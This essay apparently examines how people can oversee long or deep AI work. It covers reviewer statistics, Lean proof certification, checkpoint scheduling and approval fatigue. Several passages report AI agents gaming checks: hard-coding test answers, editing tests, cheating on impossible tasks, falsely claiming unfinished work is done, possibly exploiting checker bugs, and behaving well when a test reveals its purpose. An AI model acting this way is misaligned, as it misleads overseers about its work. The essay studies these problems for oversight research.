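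TASTE's labels record which proposals experts preferred, not which would have succeeded if carried out, so a model with better judgement than the experts could score badly. But the models' choices were sensitive to the order of the proposals, which suggests that many of their disagreements with the experts were mistakes.

### What more time buys

More time helps a reviewer who has the knowledge to use it. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had only minutes per question, and a slower audit found many conflicts with the literature. GPQA's non-experts had far longer and still did little better than guessing. They could presumably learn to answer the chemistry questions with a few years of study, but that would make them specialists.

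Even qualified reviewers seem to benefit from extra time only up to a point. Nick Black and colleagues (1998) found that the quality of reviews for the *BMJ* rose with the time reviewers spent, up to about three hours. But the reviewers chose how long to spend and may have spent longest on the papers they found hardest, which would hide some of the benefit of extra time.

*TASTE* gave the researchers about six minutes per proposal on their own and another four for discussion. A commenter on its LessWrong post objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Extra computation did seem to help Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort. But no other model improved in both of the study's test formats, and with 92 pairs, the 12-point gain could be partly luck.

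Errors that no reviewer would have caught can come to light over the years. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which many nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Such correction works best where ideas are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. It also requires that people can safely be wrong for a while. If reviewers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, its developer may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

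### What more reviewers buy

If each of five reviewers independently catches 30% of errors, the chance that all of them miss a given error is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so together they catch 83%. If they all share the same gap in their knowledge, they all miss the same 70%, and five reviewers catch no more than one. In general, if a single reviewer catches error *i* with probability *c*ᵢ, and reviewers miss it independently of one another, *k* reviewers catch on average

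$$C_k = 1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-c_i)^k$$

of the *m* errors. For the same average catch rate, the total is highest when all errors are equally hard to catch.

| How hard the errors are | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer has a 30% chance of catching any error | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| Half the errors have a 60% chance, and nobody can see the rest | 30% | 47% | 49% | 50% |
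| Everybody catches the same 30%, and nobody sees the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The peer review experiments don't exactly match any of these rows. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers caught some errors more often than others, but a moderate difference has little effect on the share of errors a group of reviewers finds. If half the reviewers catch the biased assignment of patients and 26% catch each of the other eight major errors, five reviewers would still find 80% of the nine on average. The total falls much further only if there are some errors that almost every reviewer misses. An editor or developer can't tell whether such errors exist from an average catch rate, and would need the rate for each error.

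GPQA is closer to the bottom row. Its non-experts barely beat guessing, so five of them would mostly be pooling guesses. Reviewers with different knowledge can do better than the top row. If a statistician, a pharmacologist and a cardiologist each catch a different 30% of a paper's errors, together they catch 90%.

Conference reviewing contains a lot of independent error. In 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two separate committees review each of 882 submissions. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of them. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. More reviewers per paper would make decisions more consistent by averaging out some of this error.

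More consistent decisions may not be more accurate, though. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence (2021) looked back at an earlier version of the experiment, from 2014, and found that reviewers' quality scores for accepted papers had no correlation with how often the papers were later cited. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result is a reason to doubt that adding reviewers would have picked out the best papers.

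Researchers in TASTE agreed 53% of the time before discussion. If a correct preference exists, and two researchers each find it independently with probability *q*, they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 53% would then mean that each was right about 62% of the time, and a majority of five would be right 72% of the time. But if the researchers share a mistaken belief about how future AI systems will behave, they will agree more often without being right more often. And if they have different priorities, a majority vote only shows which priority is more popular.

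AI reviewers are especially likely to miss the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect models that share weights, training data or training methods to make correlated errors. Using models from different developers may not solve this. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

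Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. Suppose each of five reviewers catches 30% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound work, which gives each an informedness (catch rate minus false alarm rate) of 0.20. If their false alarms are independent, a team that acts on any flag will wrongly flag 41% of sound work. The team's informedness is still 0.42 if their catches are independent too. But if all five catch the same 30% of errors, it falls to −0.11, which is worse than a single reviewer's.

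### Studies that vary difficulty and length together

Most of the evidence so far varies either the length of the work or the knowledge it requires. *ProcessBench* (2024), by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, covers a range of both. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. For each solution, a model has to find the earliest wrong step or confirm that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which it finds that exact step and the share of correct solutions it passes, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

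| Problems | Average steps | GPT-4o | QwQ-32B-Preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | About 5 | 79 | 88 | 93 |
| MATH (school competitions) | 6 to 7 | 64 | 79 | 89 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | About 9 | 51 | 58 | 87 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | About 8 | 54 | 61 | 82 |

Scores fell as the problems got harder, but the solutions also got longer, which could explain part of the drop. If we treat GPT-4o's score as its chance of judging a whole solution correctly, and every step as equally hard to judge, going from five steps to nine would lower the score from 79 to about 66. It fell to 51 on OlympiadBench, so the harder mathematics probably contributed as well. For o1-mini, the same calculation gives 88 on OlympiadBench and 89 on Omni-MATH, and its actual scores were 87 and 82. The stronger reviewer, o1-mini, therefore seems to have lost less to difficulty,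 although this rough estimate treats a combined score as a simple probability.

All three models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about today's best ones. ProcessBench also leaves out some of the disagreement that makes deep work hard to judge, because its annotators discarded a solution when they couldn't get three people to agree on where the first error was.

The benchmark shows that a correct final answer becomes weaker evidence of sound reasoning as problems get harder. About 4% of the correct answers to school exercises came from solutions with a wrong step, compared with about half of the correct answers to Omni-MATH problems. A developer who rewards only the final answer would reward all of those flawed solutions.

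Later benchmarks used longer and harder work but didn't separate the effects of length and difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, Yancheng He and colleagues (2025) tested reviewers on much longer reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics, science and programming. The best reviewer scored only about 41 on their combined measure of accuracy. *Hard2Verify* (2025) used frontier models' solutions to recent, very hard mathematics problems, and human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. Both benchmarks used different problems and different solution-writing models from ProcessBench, so we can't attribute a lower score to length or difficulty alone.

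A better experiment would use the same reviewers and plant either an easy or a subtle error in a proof, then surround it with either five or fifty routine steps. Comparing the four versions would show the separate effects of length and subtlety, and whether each makes the other worse. Martin and Roger's monitors read the same dangerous action after different amounts of harmless text, and GPQA gave the same short questions to people with different knowledge. Neither design tests whether specialists keep their advantage over non-experts when the flaw is on page 200 of a long document.

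## Work that can be checked cheaply, whatever its length or depth

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was deep and long, at 17 million lines of code. One person would need about 17 years of full-time work to read it at 500 lines an hour, a rate often recommended for code review, and only an expert in number theory could judge it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

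This was possible because Alpöge had published the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An ordinary proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes all of them. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check requires no knowledge of number theory.

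When software checks a proof, a longer proof takes more computing time but no more human attention. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker processed about 1.47 million definitions, theorems and other declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

### What people still had to confirm

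A kernel can establish only that the code proves some formal statement. People had to confirm that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, the Lean version is that for every complex number *s*,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The Riemann hypothesis has always excluded the negative even numbers, which are known zeros of the zeta function. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because of how Lean works. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so the library assigns it one. A reviewer has to know why these exclusions are there and also check the definition of ζ, because if it were wrong, the same formula would state a different theorem.

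Experts had already done most of this work. The statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which has more than 700 contributors. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had presented it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. Two independent programs compared Mathlib's statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves and found that they matched.

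A formal proof can also assume what it is supposed to prove, because Lean lets an author declare anything as an axiom. A reviewer therefore has Lean list every axiom that the theorem depends on. Sutherland's list had three entries, all standard in Lean. One is a form of the axiom of choice, and the other two are technical rules about when statements or objects count as equal.

The checker may have a bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such results, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find and exploit such a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these have formal proofs that, assuming set theory, they can't accept a false proof. The communities also ran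 the checks on an exported copy containing only the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than one two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version had the same theorem statements as the original and that six different kernels accepted it. Shortening the proof hardly changed what people had to judge, because they still had to understand the same statements.

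Nobody had to understand the argument to certify it. Rubinstein has been writing an account of it in the style of ordinary mathematics, with help from several AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further claims, none of which it proved outright. Mathematicians need an account like this to use the ideas elsewhere, but not to know whether the theorem is true.

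A formal proof takes little effort to check, but somebody has to write it first, and until recently that took a great deal of work. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days. AI has made it much easier to put mathematics into a checkable form. But nobody has a formal language for a memo on the right dose of a heart drug, so its reviewers still need medical expertise.

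### When the statement is the difficult part

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short because Mathlib already contains the zeta function, but other theorems take thousands of lines to state. Xena describes a formal proof, by an AI system from the company Axiom, of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the classification. Someone could read 5,600 lines in a couple of days, but only a specialist could tell whether each definition describes the right group. The proof checker saves people from reviewing a very long proof, but they still have to review the definitions, which is a fairly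 short job that requires deep expertise.

Even a short statement can be subtly wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena shows a Lean version for all "natural numbers" that looks correct, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would soon be noticed, since the statement is false and no proof of it would pass. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may be easy to prove, and the checker will rightly accept the proof.

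Lean code can also cover less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with accompanying Lean code for 290 theorems, according to Xena. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered the main results, but a reader could easily assume it did.

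A committee of five experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this kind of theory to describe the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that the theory is mathematically well defined. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question is whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

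The Yang–Mills committee also had a formal proof, but its check took much longer than certifying the Riemann hypothesis. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still checking whether OpenAI's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and they had finished by 25 November. The committee had to decide what would count as success when it already had the proof, whereas the Riemann hypothesis had an accepted formal statement before anyone proved it.

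The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on. A proof checker can't detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas. Judging credit requires knowledge of the literature, so it remains deep work even when a machine can check every step of the proof.

First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, uses human reviewers to judge whether answers are correct, clear and properly credit earlier work. In October, thirty experts met for two days to grade five AI systems' answers to ten problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. This took more than one day of an expert's time per answer. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems at a total cost of $36, but the reviewers considered the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. A more elaborate system built on the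 same model solved nine, with adequate citations in seven. Formal proofs would have saved the experts most of the work of checking correctness, but they would still have had to judge citations and clarity themselves.

### Months of software work

Tests can check long software projects, though less completely than a proof checker checks deep mathematics. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt discusses software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results can be verified easily and with few resources. A good example is building a replacement for an existing program, because the developer can run the original on any input to get the correct output.

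Greenblatt gave agents two projects of this kind, each of which would take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, their program came close to or surpassed a large commercial one in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and sometimes had to tell the agents to keep going or clean up their code.

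Greenblatt estimated from this and similar demonstrations that the 50% horizon on such tasks was around 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and that a factor well over 100 was plausible. The estimate covers tasks that don't need many new ideas. Greenblatt had previously expected a factor of about 4. With METR's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks, and a factor of 100 gives about seven months. These are one researcher's estimates from a few projects, without METR's repeated runs and timed humans. They also apply only to a 50% chance of success, and Greenblatt expected the 90% horizon to be hours or days even at the end of 2026.

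METR's suite is also scored automatically, so automatic scoring alone can't explain the gap. Whether the agent can run a good check itself while it works matters more. Greenblatt separates tasks the agent can check from tasks only the developer can readily check, and thinks performance differs much more between these two groups than between developer-checkable tasks and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Other differences between the tasks also contribute, such as how well an agent can make progress through small improvements.

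An agent that can run tests doesn't have to get everything right the first time. It writes tests, runs them, fixes what fails and runs them again. Failed tests reveal earlier bad decisions, which in the two-state model means a higher chance of repair at each step. The tests can also be wrong, so Greenblatt suggests having several AI systems write them independently, or having the agent keep improving them.

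The same tests also save the reviewer time. If the agents in a months-long project write 200,000 lines of code, reading all of it at 500 lines an hour would take 400 hours, while the tests might run in an hour. But the tests only cover what somebody thought to test. A replacement program can match the original on every sample file and still have a security hole or be impossible to maintain. Greenblatt found the code quality low in both projects, and a person would have to read at least some of the code to discover that.

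Some results are easy to verify, but verifying them is expensive. To find out whether a change makes the training of a large AI model more efficient without harming the model, a developer may have to run a costly experiment. An agent that can run only three such experiments can't keep trying changes until one works, so it has to choose well which ones to test from the start.

Easy checks also help less when the agent has to come up with good ideas. Greenblatt gave agents an AI research task that was easy to verify but involved improving something already well optimised. They made only a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress, mostly because they chose poor ideas and spent their time on small adjustments. The reviewer's job was still easy, since a benchmark showed how little the agents had achieved.

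### How managers choose what to check

Managers have long had to oversee work that they can't watch in full or don't fully understand. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argued that the right form of control depends on whether the manager can measure the output and whether the manager understands the process well enough to know which actions lead to a good result. These two conditions give four cases, and the last column of the table adds an AI task to each.

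| Can the output be measured? | Is the process understood? | What to check | Ouchi's example | AI task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Output or behaviour | The Apollo moon programme | Renaming a function across 2,000 files |
| Yes | No | Output | A fashion boutique | The Riemann hypothesis proof |
| No | Yes | Behaviour | A tin can factory | Handling refunds under fixed rules |
| No | No | Neither works well, so rely on shared goals | A research laboratory | A year-long research programme |

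A boutique owner may not be able to say what makes a good salesperson, but can count the sales. Similarly, a reviewer can accept the Riemann hypothesis proof without following the argument. By contrast, the refund agent's final reply may not show that it skipped an eligibility check, but the reviewer knows the right procedure and can look for the check in the transcript. In AI, checking output is called outcome supervision, and checking behaviour is called process supervision.

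Task duration doesn't appear in the matrix, but it affects how long some checks take. Watching behaviour takes longer when there is more of it, while counting sales or running a proof checker takes little of anyone's time. Intellectual depth is closer to Ouchi's question about the process, but the answer depends on who is supervising. *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations*, a study of software development, argues that knowledge of the task is a key factor in which type of control people use. An experienced programmer could supervise an agent's steps, while a manager without that background could only check whether the program works.

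Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, tested related ideas on the pay of retail salespeople in 54 stores. A salary rewards behaviour (doing the job as instructed), while a commission rewards output. Eisenhardt expected stores to rely more on salaries when the job was more programmable, meaning the employer could specify the right behaviour in advance. Programmability was indeed strongly related to the choice of pay. This is evidence about how employers choose, not about whether the stores that followed the pattern had better staff or higher sales. Selling in a shop is also far simpler than most work where AI oversight is difficult.

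Clan control, Ouchi's answer for the research laboratory, is hard to apply to AI. A laboratory hires people who already care about good research, and years of training and shared work strengthen those values. In *Markets, bureaucracies and clans*, Ouchi (1980) argues that this form of control is efficient when performance is hard to judge and there is little conflict between people's goals. A developer would first have to establish that an AI system's goals match the developer's own, which is among the hardest things to measure.

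### Checks that an agent can game

A check on output works badly when the agent can pass it without doing the work. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts lists, then tests it on ten examples. The agent could write a program that recognises those ten lists and returns stored answers, or it could edit the tests if it has access to them. Either way the tests would pass, and training on the results would reward cheating.

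Gaming matters most when honest success is unlikely. Suppose each attempt has a chance *g* of being correct and a chance *b* of being wrong but passing anyway, and the agent tries again until something passes. The share of accepted work that is wrong is then

$$\frac{b}{g+b}$$

If *b* is 1% and *g* is 30%, about 3% of accepted work is wrong. If the task is so hard that *g* is only 0.5%, the share rises to 67%, although the tests still catch about 99% of wrong attempts. Long software projects are feasible because the agent can keep trying, but each new attempt is also another chance to find a gap in the tests. Real agents learn from failed attempts, so *g* and *b* won't stay constant, but a weak set of tests can fail badly on a hard task even if it worked well on easy ones.

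On an impossible task, *g* is zero, so a model can pass only by gaming the check. Developers use such tasks to see what a model does when it can't succeed honestly. Bowkis and colleagues report results from system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples, an extreme form of overselling unfinished work.

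The two percentages measure different behaviour, so they can't show which model was more honest. They also don't measure how often either model cheats on ordinary work, where it can usually pass the tests by doing the job. But a developer rarely knows in advance whether a difficult task is possible, and would rely on the tests most when the agent has the strongest reason to cheat.

Developers can make gaming harder by keeping some tests hidden and preventing the agent from editing the rest. Hidden tests would expose the sorting program that had memorised ten lists, but they wouldn't reveal a security hole if nobody had written a test for it. Formal proofs are much harder to game, because a proof covers every case and the reviewer can settle the statement to be proved before the work starts. Their main weakness is that the statement may not capture what people wanted, as happened at first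 with Yang–Mills.

AI safety developers often can't test directly for what they want, because it isn't safe to put a model in charge of something dangerous to see whether it causes harm. They use substitutes instead, such as honesty tests. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI research agent that builds a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it may behave well because the name reveals the test's purpose. The score would be easy to compute and look reassuring, but a reviewer would have to examine how the agent built the test to discover that the score means very little.

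## Checkpoints: how often to stop and review

When no quick and easy test exists, someone has to stop the agent and review its work. A team that stops it every few minutes spends most of its time reviewing, while one that waits until the end may find that an early error has ruined days of work. Engineers who run long computations on unreliable machines face a similar trade-off. They save the computation's state periodically so that it can resume from the last save after a crash. In 1974 John Young worked out roughly how often they should do this, and the same arithmetic gives a first estimate of how often to review an agent.

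### The square-root rule

Suppose a review takes *C* minutes, the agent makes *r* errors per minute of work, and a review follows every *T* minutes of work. The reviewer catches every error at the next checkpoint, and the agent then redoes everything from the error onwards. An error is equally likely at any point between two reviews, so it wastes *T*/2 minutes on average. The overhead, in extra minutes per minute of useful work, is

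$$O(T)=\frac{C}{T}+\frac{rT}{2}, \qquad T^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{r}}, \qquad O(T^{*})=\sqrt{2Cr}$$

where *T*\* is the interval with the lowest overhead. With ten minutes per review and one error per eight hours, *T*\* is about 98 minutes and the overhead is about 20%. Half of that goes on reviews and half on repeated work. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) notes the same balance in computing, where waste is lowest when the two costs are equal.

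Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) give a short derivation of Young's rule for data centres in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*. The average loss is *T*/2 both for a data-centre crash, which destroys the work done since the last save, and for an agent's error, which spoils the work that comes after it. The paper also recommends keeping more than one saved version, because the latest may already contain the error. This advice applies equally to an agent's work.

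Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors still needs half as many reviews. The square root also reduces the effect of misjudging the error rate. If a team's estimate is off by a factor of four, its review interval is off by only a factor of two, which raises the overhead in the example from 20% to 26%. *Checkpointing to minimize completion time for Inter-dependent Parallel Processes on Volunteer Grids* (2016) reports that efficiency in computing is similarly insensitive to such mistakes.

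John Daly refined the rule in 2006 to include the time *R* that it takes to restart after a failure:

$$T^{*}=\sqrt{2C\left(\tfrac{1}{r}+R\right)}-C$$

With a ten-minute restart, the interval in the example falls from 98 minutes to 89. Both versions require the average time between errors to be long compared with the length of a review. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) notes that both also assume that the failure rate is constant and that every checkpoint takes the same amount of time.

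A review takes longer after three hours of work than after one because there is more to read. This doesn't change the best interval if reading takes a fixed time per minute of the agent's work, since the total reading time is then the same however the team divides it up. Only the fixed part of each review affects the interval, such as the time a reviewer needs to remember what the project is about. For independent edits that might be one minute, which gives an interval of 31 minutes and an overhead of 6%. A mathematician who needs an hour to get back into an argument should review about every four hours, at an overhead of 50%. At the same error rate, deep work therefore needs fewer and longer reviews.

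A constant error rate is a reasonable starting assumption, though the evidence is thin. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, had 106 agents each work through 20 data analysis tasks. The agents gave a wrong or missing answer on 31% of the first ten tasks and 29% of the last ten, even though the share of tasks they began by inspecting the data fell from 83% to 68%. But these were separate tasks, so an error in one didn't spoil the next. Zhao's estimates suggest that the error rate rises within a single task. If so, reviews should get closer together as the work goes on. A review may also slow that rise, since Zhao's small model returned to its short-task error rate once it had a confirmed intermediate result.

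### When the reviewer misses errors

Suppose the reviewer catches each error with probability *d* at every visit, independently of earlier visits. An error waits *T*/2 on average for the first visit and then survives another 1/*d* − 1 intervals. The overhead and the best interval become

$$O(T)=\frac{C}{T}+rT\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right), \qquad T^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{C}{r\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right)}}$$

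which is Young's rule when *d* is 1. The table keeps the ten-minute review and the one error per eight hours. It is illustrative arithmetic, and nobody has measured these values for a real agent and reviewer.

| Catch rate per visit | Best interval | Average time before the reviewer catches an error | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98 min | 49 min | 20% |
| 80% | 80 min | 60 min | 25% |
| 50% | 57 min | 85 min | 35% |
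| 30% | 41 min | 117 min | 49% |

A reviewer who catches 30% of errors per visit should check the work more than twice as often as one who catches every error, and the total overhead still more than doubles. False alarms also add time. If one 10-minute review in ten raises a false alarm that takes another half hour to dismiss, the average review takes 13 minutes.

The formula assumes that each review offers a fresh chance to catch an old error. For that to be true, either the reviewer must reread earlier work, which makes later reviews longer, or the error must leave traces in the new work. The reviewer must also have missed the error by chance. A reviewer who overlooked a wrong edit when tired may well see it next time, but one who doesn't know that two drugs interact will approve the same dose at every review.

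A reviewer might always catch 30% of errors and never be able to see the other 70%. The average catch rate is still 30%, so the formula gives a review interval of 41 minutes. Over 80 hours of work, the agent makes ten errors on average, and seven of them survive however often the reviewer looks. If each review had an independent 30% chance of catching each error, only about 0.2 errors would survive the final review. For the errors this reviewer can see, the best interval is about three hours, so a team that follows the formula reviews more than four times as often as it should and gains very little.

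More frequent reviews help when reviewers miss errors because their attention lapses, as is typical in long work, but do little when they lack the knowledge to spot the errors, which is the typical problem in deep work. A second reviewer with different knowledge would help more there, provided the two don't tend to miss the same errors. To find out which problem it has, a team can plant errors, have the same person review the work twice, and record how many of the errors missed the first time that person catches the second time.

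### A schedule based on how people handle errors

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a more detailed model for agents that operate websites and other software. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most participants followed the same cycle. They checked whether the final result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem. They then told the agent how to correct the first wrong step and waited while it redid the rest.

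The model uses the time each part of the cycle takes. Let *V*(*i*) be the expected time still needed when the user has approved everything up to step *i*, leaving out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule. If the next check comes at step *j*, the expected time is

$$T(i,j)=c_j+P_{ij}\,V(j)+\sum_{m=i+1}^{j}Q_{im}\left[\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} g_k+f_m+\sum_{k=m}^{j} a_k+V(m-1)\right]$$

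and *V*(*i*) is the smallest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all possible next checks. Here *c* is the time to confirm, *g* to diagnose one step, *f* to explain the correction and *a* to redo one step. *P*ᵢⱼ is the chance that all the steps from *i* + 1 to *j* are right, and *Q*ᵢₘ is the chance that the first error comes at step *m*.

Suppose the user has approved step 4 and next checks at step 8. If all is well, the user has spent only the time to confirm, and now chooses the next checkpoint after step 8. If the first error was at step 6, the user inspects steps 5 and 6 and explains the mistake, and the agent redoes steps 6 to 8. The approved work now ends at step 5, because the agent may get step 6 wrong again. A computer works backwards from the last step, which is always checked, to find the best next checkpoint for every starting point. Unlike the square-root rule, this method lets the error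 rate and the time spent on checking and corrections differ from step to step, so checks can cluster around the unreliable steps.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents on a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and at the error rates used in the model, an agent would complete any of them without an error about a third of the time. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks on the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The average time was 229 seconds with the schedule and 265 with the single check, a difference of 13.54%, and 39 people (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

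The time saved depended heavily on where the agent went wrong. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. People also spent 38% less time on each confirmation because they had fewer steps to consider.

All the runs in this comparison contained a planted error. On a run without an error, extra checks only take time, so the saving would shrink with a more reliable agent. In the test with people, the researchers compared their schedule only with a single check at the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether it beats stopping every four steps. Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the total time. Someone who did other work while waiting would lose less from a long redo and more from each interruption.

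Every approved step also counts as correct in the model. If a user approves a wrong step 6 at the step 8 check, any later search for the cause starts at step 9, after the error. Zhou and colleagues saw such misses even in their first small study, where participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. In two of these, the agent had booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it wasn't clear that this was wrong. In the other three, all in the cooking game, people noticed that the result was wrong but overlooked the original error because they expected the agent to correct itself. The researchers limit the model to tasks with a clear line between right and wrong, which excludes much deep work.

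### How long poor judgement can stay hidden

The psychologist Elliott Jaques ranked jobs by their time-span of discretion, the longest time someone could keep exercising slightly substandard judgement before their manager would be sure to notice. He developed the idea at the Glacier Metal Company in London and set it out in *Measurement of Responsibility* (1956). A typist whose supervisor reads every letter the same evening has a time-span of a day. A research director may have one of several years, because it can take that long to find out that a project was the wrong choice.

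This differs from task duration. The renaming job takes two days by hand, but a search finds leftover names within minutes. The memo on a heart drug takes an afternoon to write, but a wrong dose might take months to show up in patients. In later work, including *Requisite Organization* (1989), Jaques instead defined time-span by the target completion time of the longest task in a job, which is much closer to task duration. Under that definition, the renaming job would have a longer time-span than the memo.

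Jaques's main evidence was that people in jobs with the same time-span tended to name similar salaries as fair, even in different occupations. Roy Richardson tested this at Honeywell and reported a correlation of about 0.86 between time-span and the pay that employees considered fair, in *Fair Pay and Work* (1971). The correlation is strong, but senior jobs have both longer time-spans and higher pay, so employees' sense of fairness may reflect the existing pay scale. The correlation also doesn't show that managers who review work at these intervals catch more errors.

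Another weakness of the measure for judging oversight is that it relies on managers to estimate how long poor work would go unnoticed. A manager who can't recognise poor work may give far too short a time. A job with a short time-span can also still be hard. A surgeon's mistake may become obvious within the hour, but learning to avoid it takes years of training.

Jaques's original question is still worth asking before delegating work to an agent. Zhou and colleagues assume that an error can't stay hidden past a check. In the earlier example with a 30% catch rate, the reviewer checked every 41 minutes, yet errors lasted almost two hours on average. If only a patient's reaction can reveal that a dose is wrong, a daily review of the agent's work doesn't shorten the time-span.

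### What people do when asked to approve

Coding agents can ask for approval before every command that might do damage, which puts a checkpoint at nearly every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 3% of the commands were bad, perfectly attentive users would approve 97%.

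Anthropic therefore tested people's attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

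The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual. Anthropic didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they did so at the 3% rate of ordinary users, their informedness would be only about 0.11. The drop over a session fits the research on vigilance and rare targets, but some of it may come from a change in who was still being asked, because people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner.

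The reviewer also gets only one chance to catch an error at each of these checkpoints. Under the interval formula, a later review can catch what an earlier one missed, but a second review does little good after an approved command has deleted a database.

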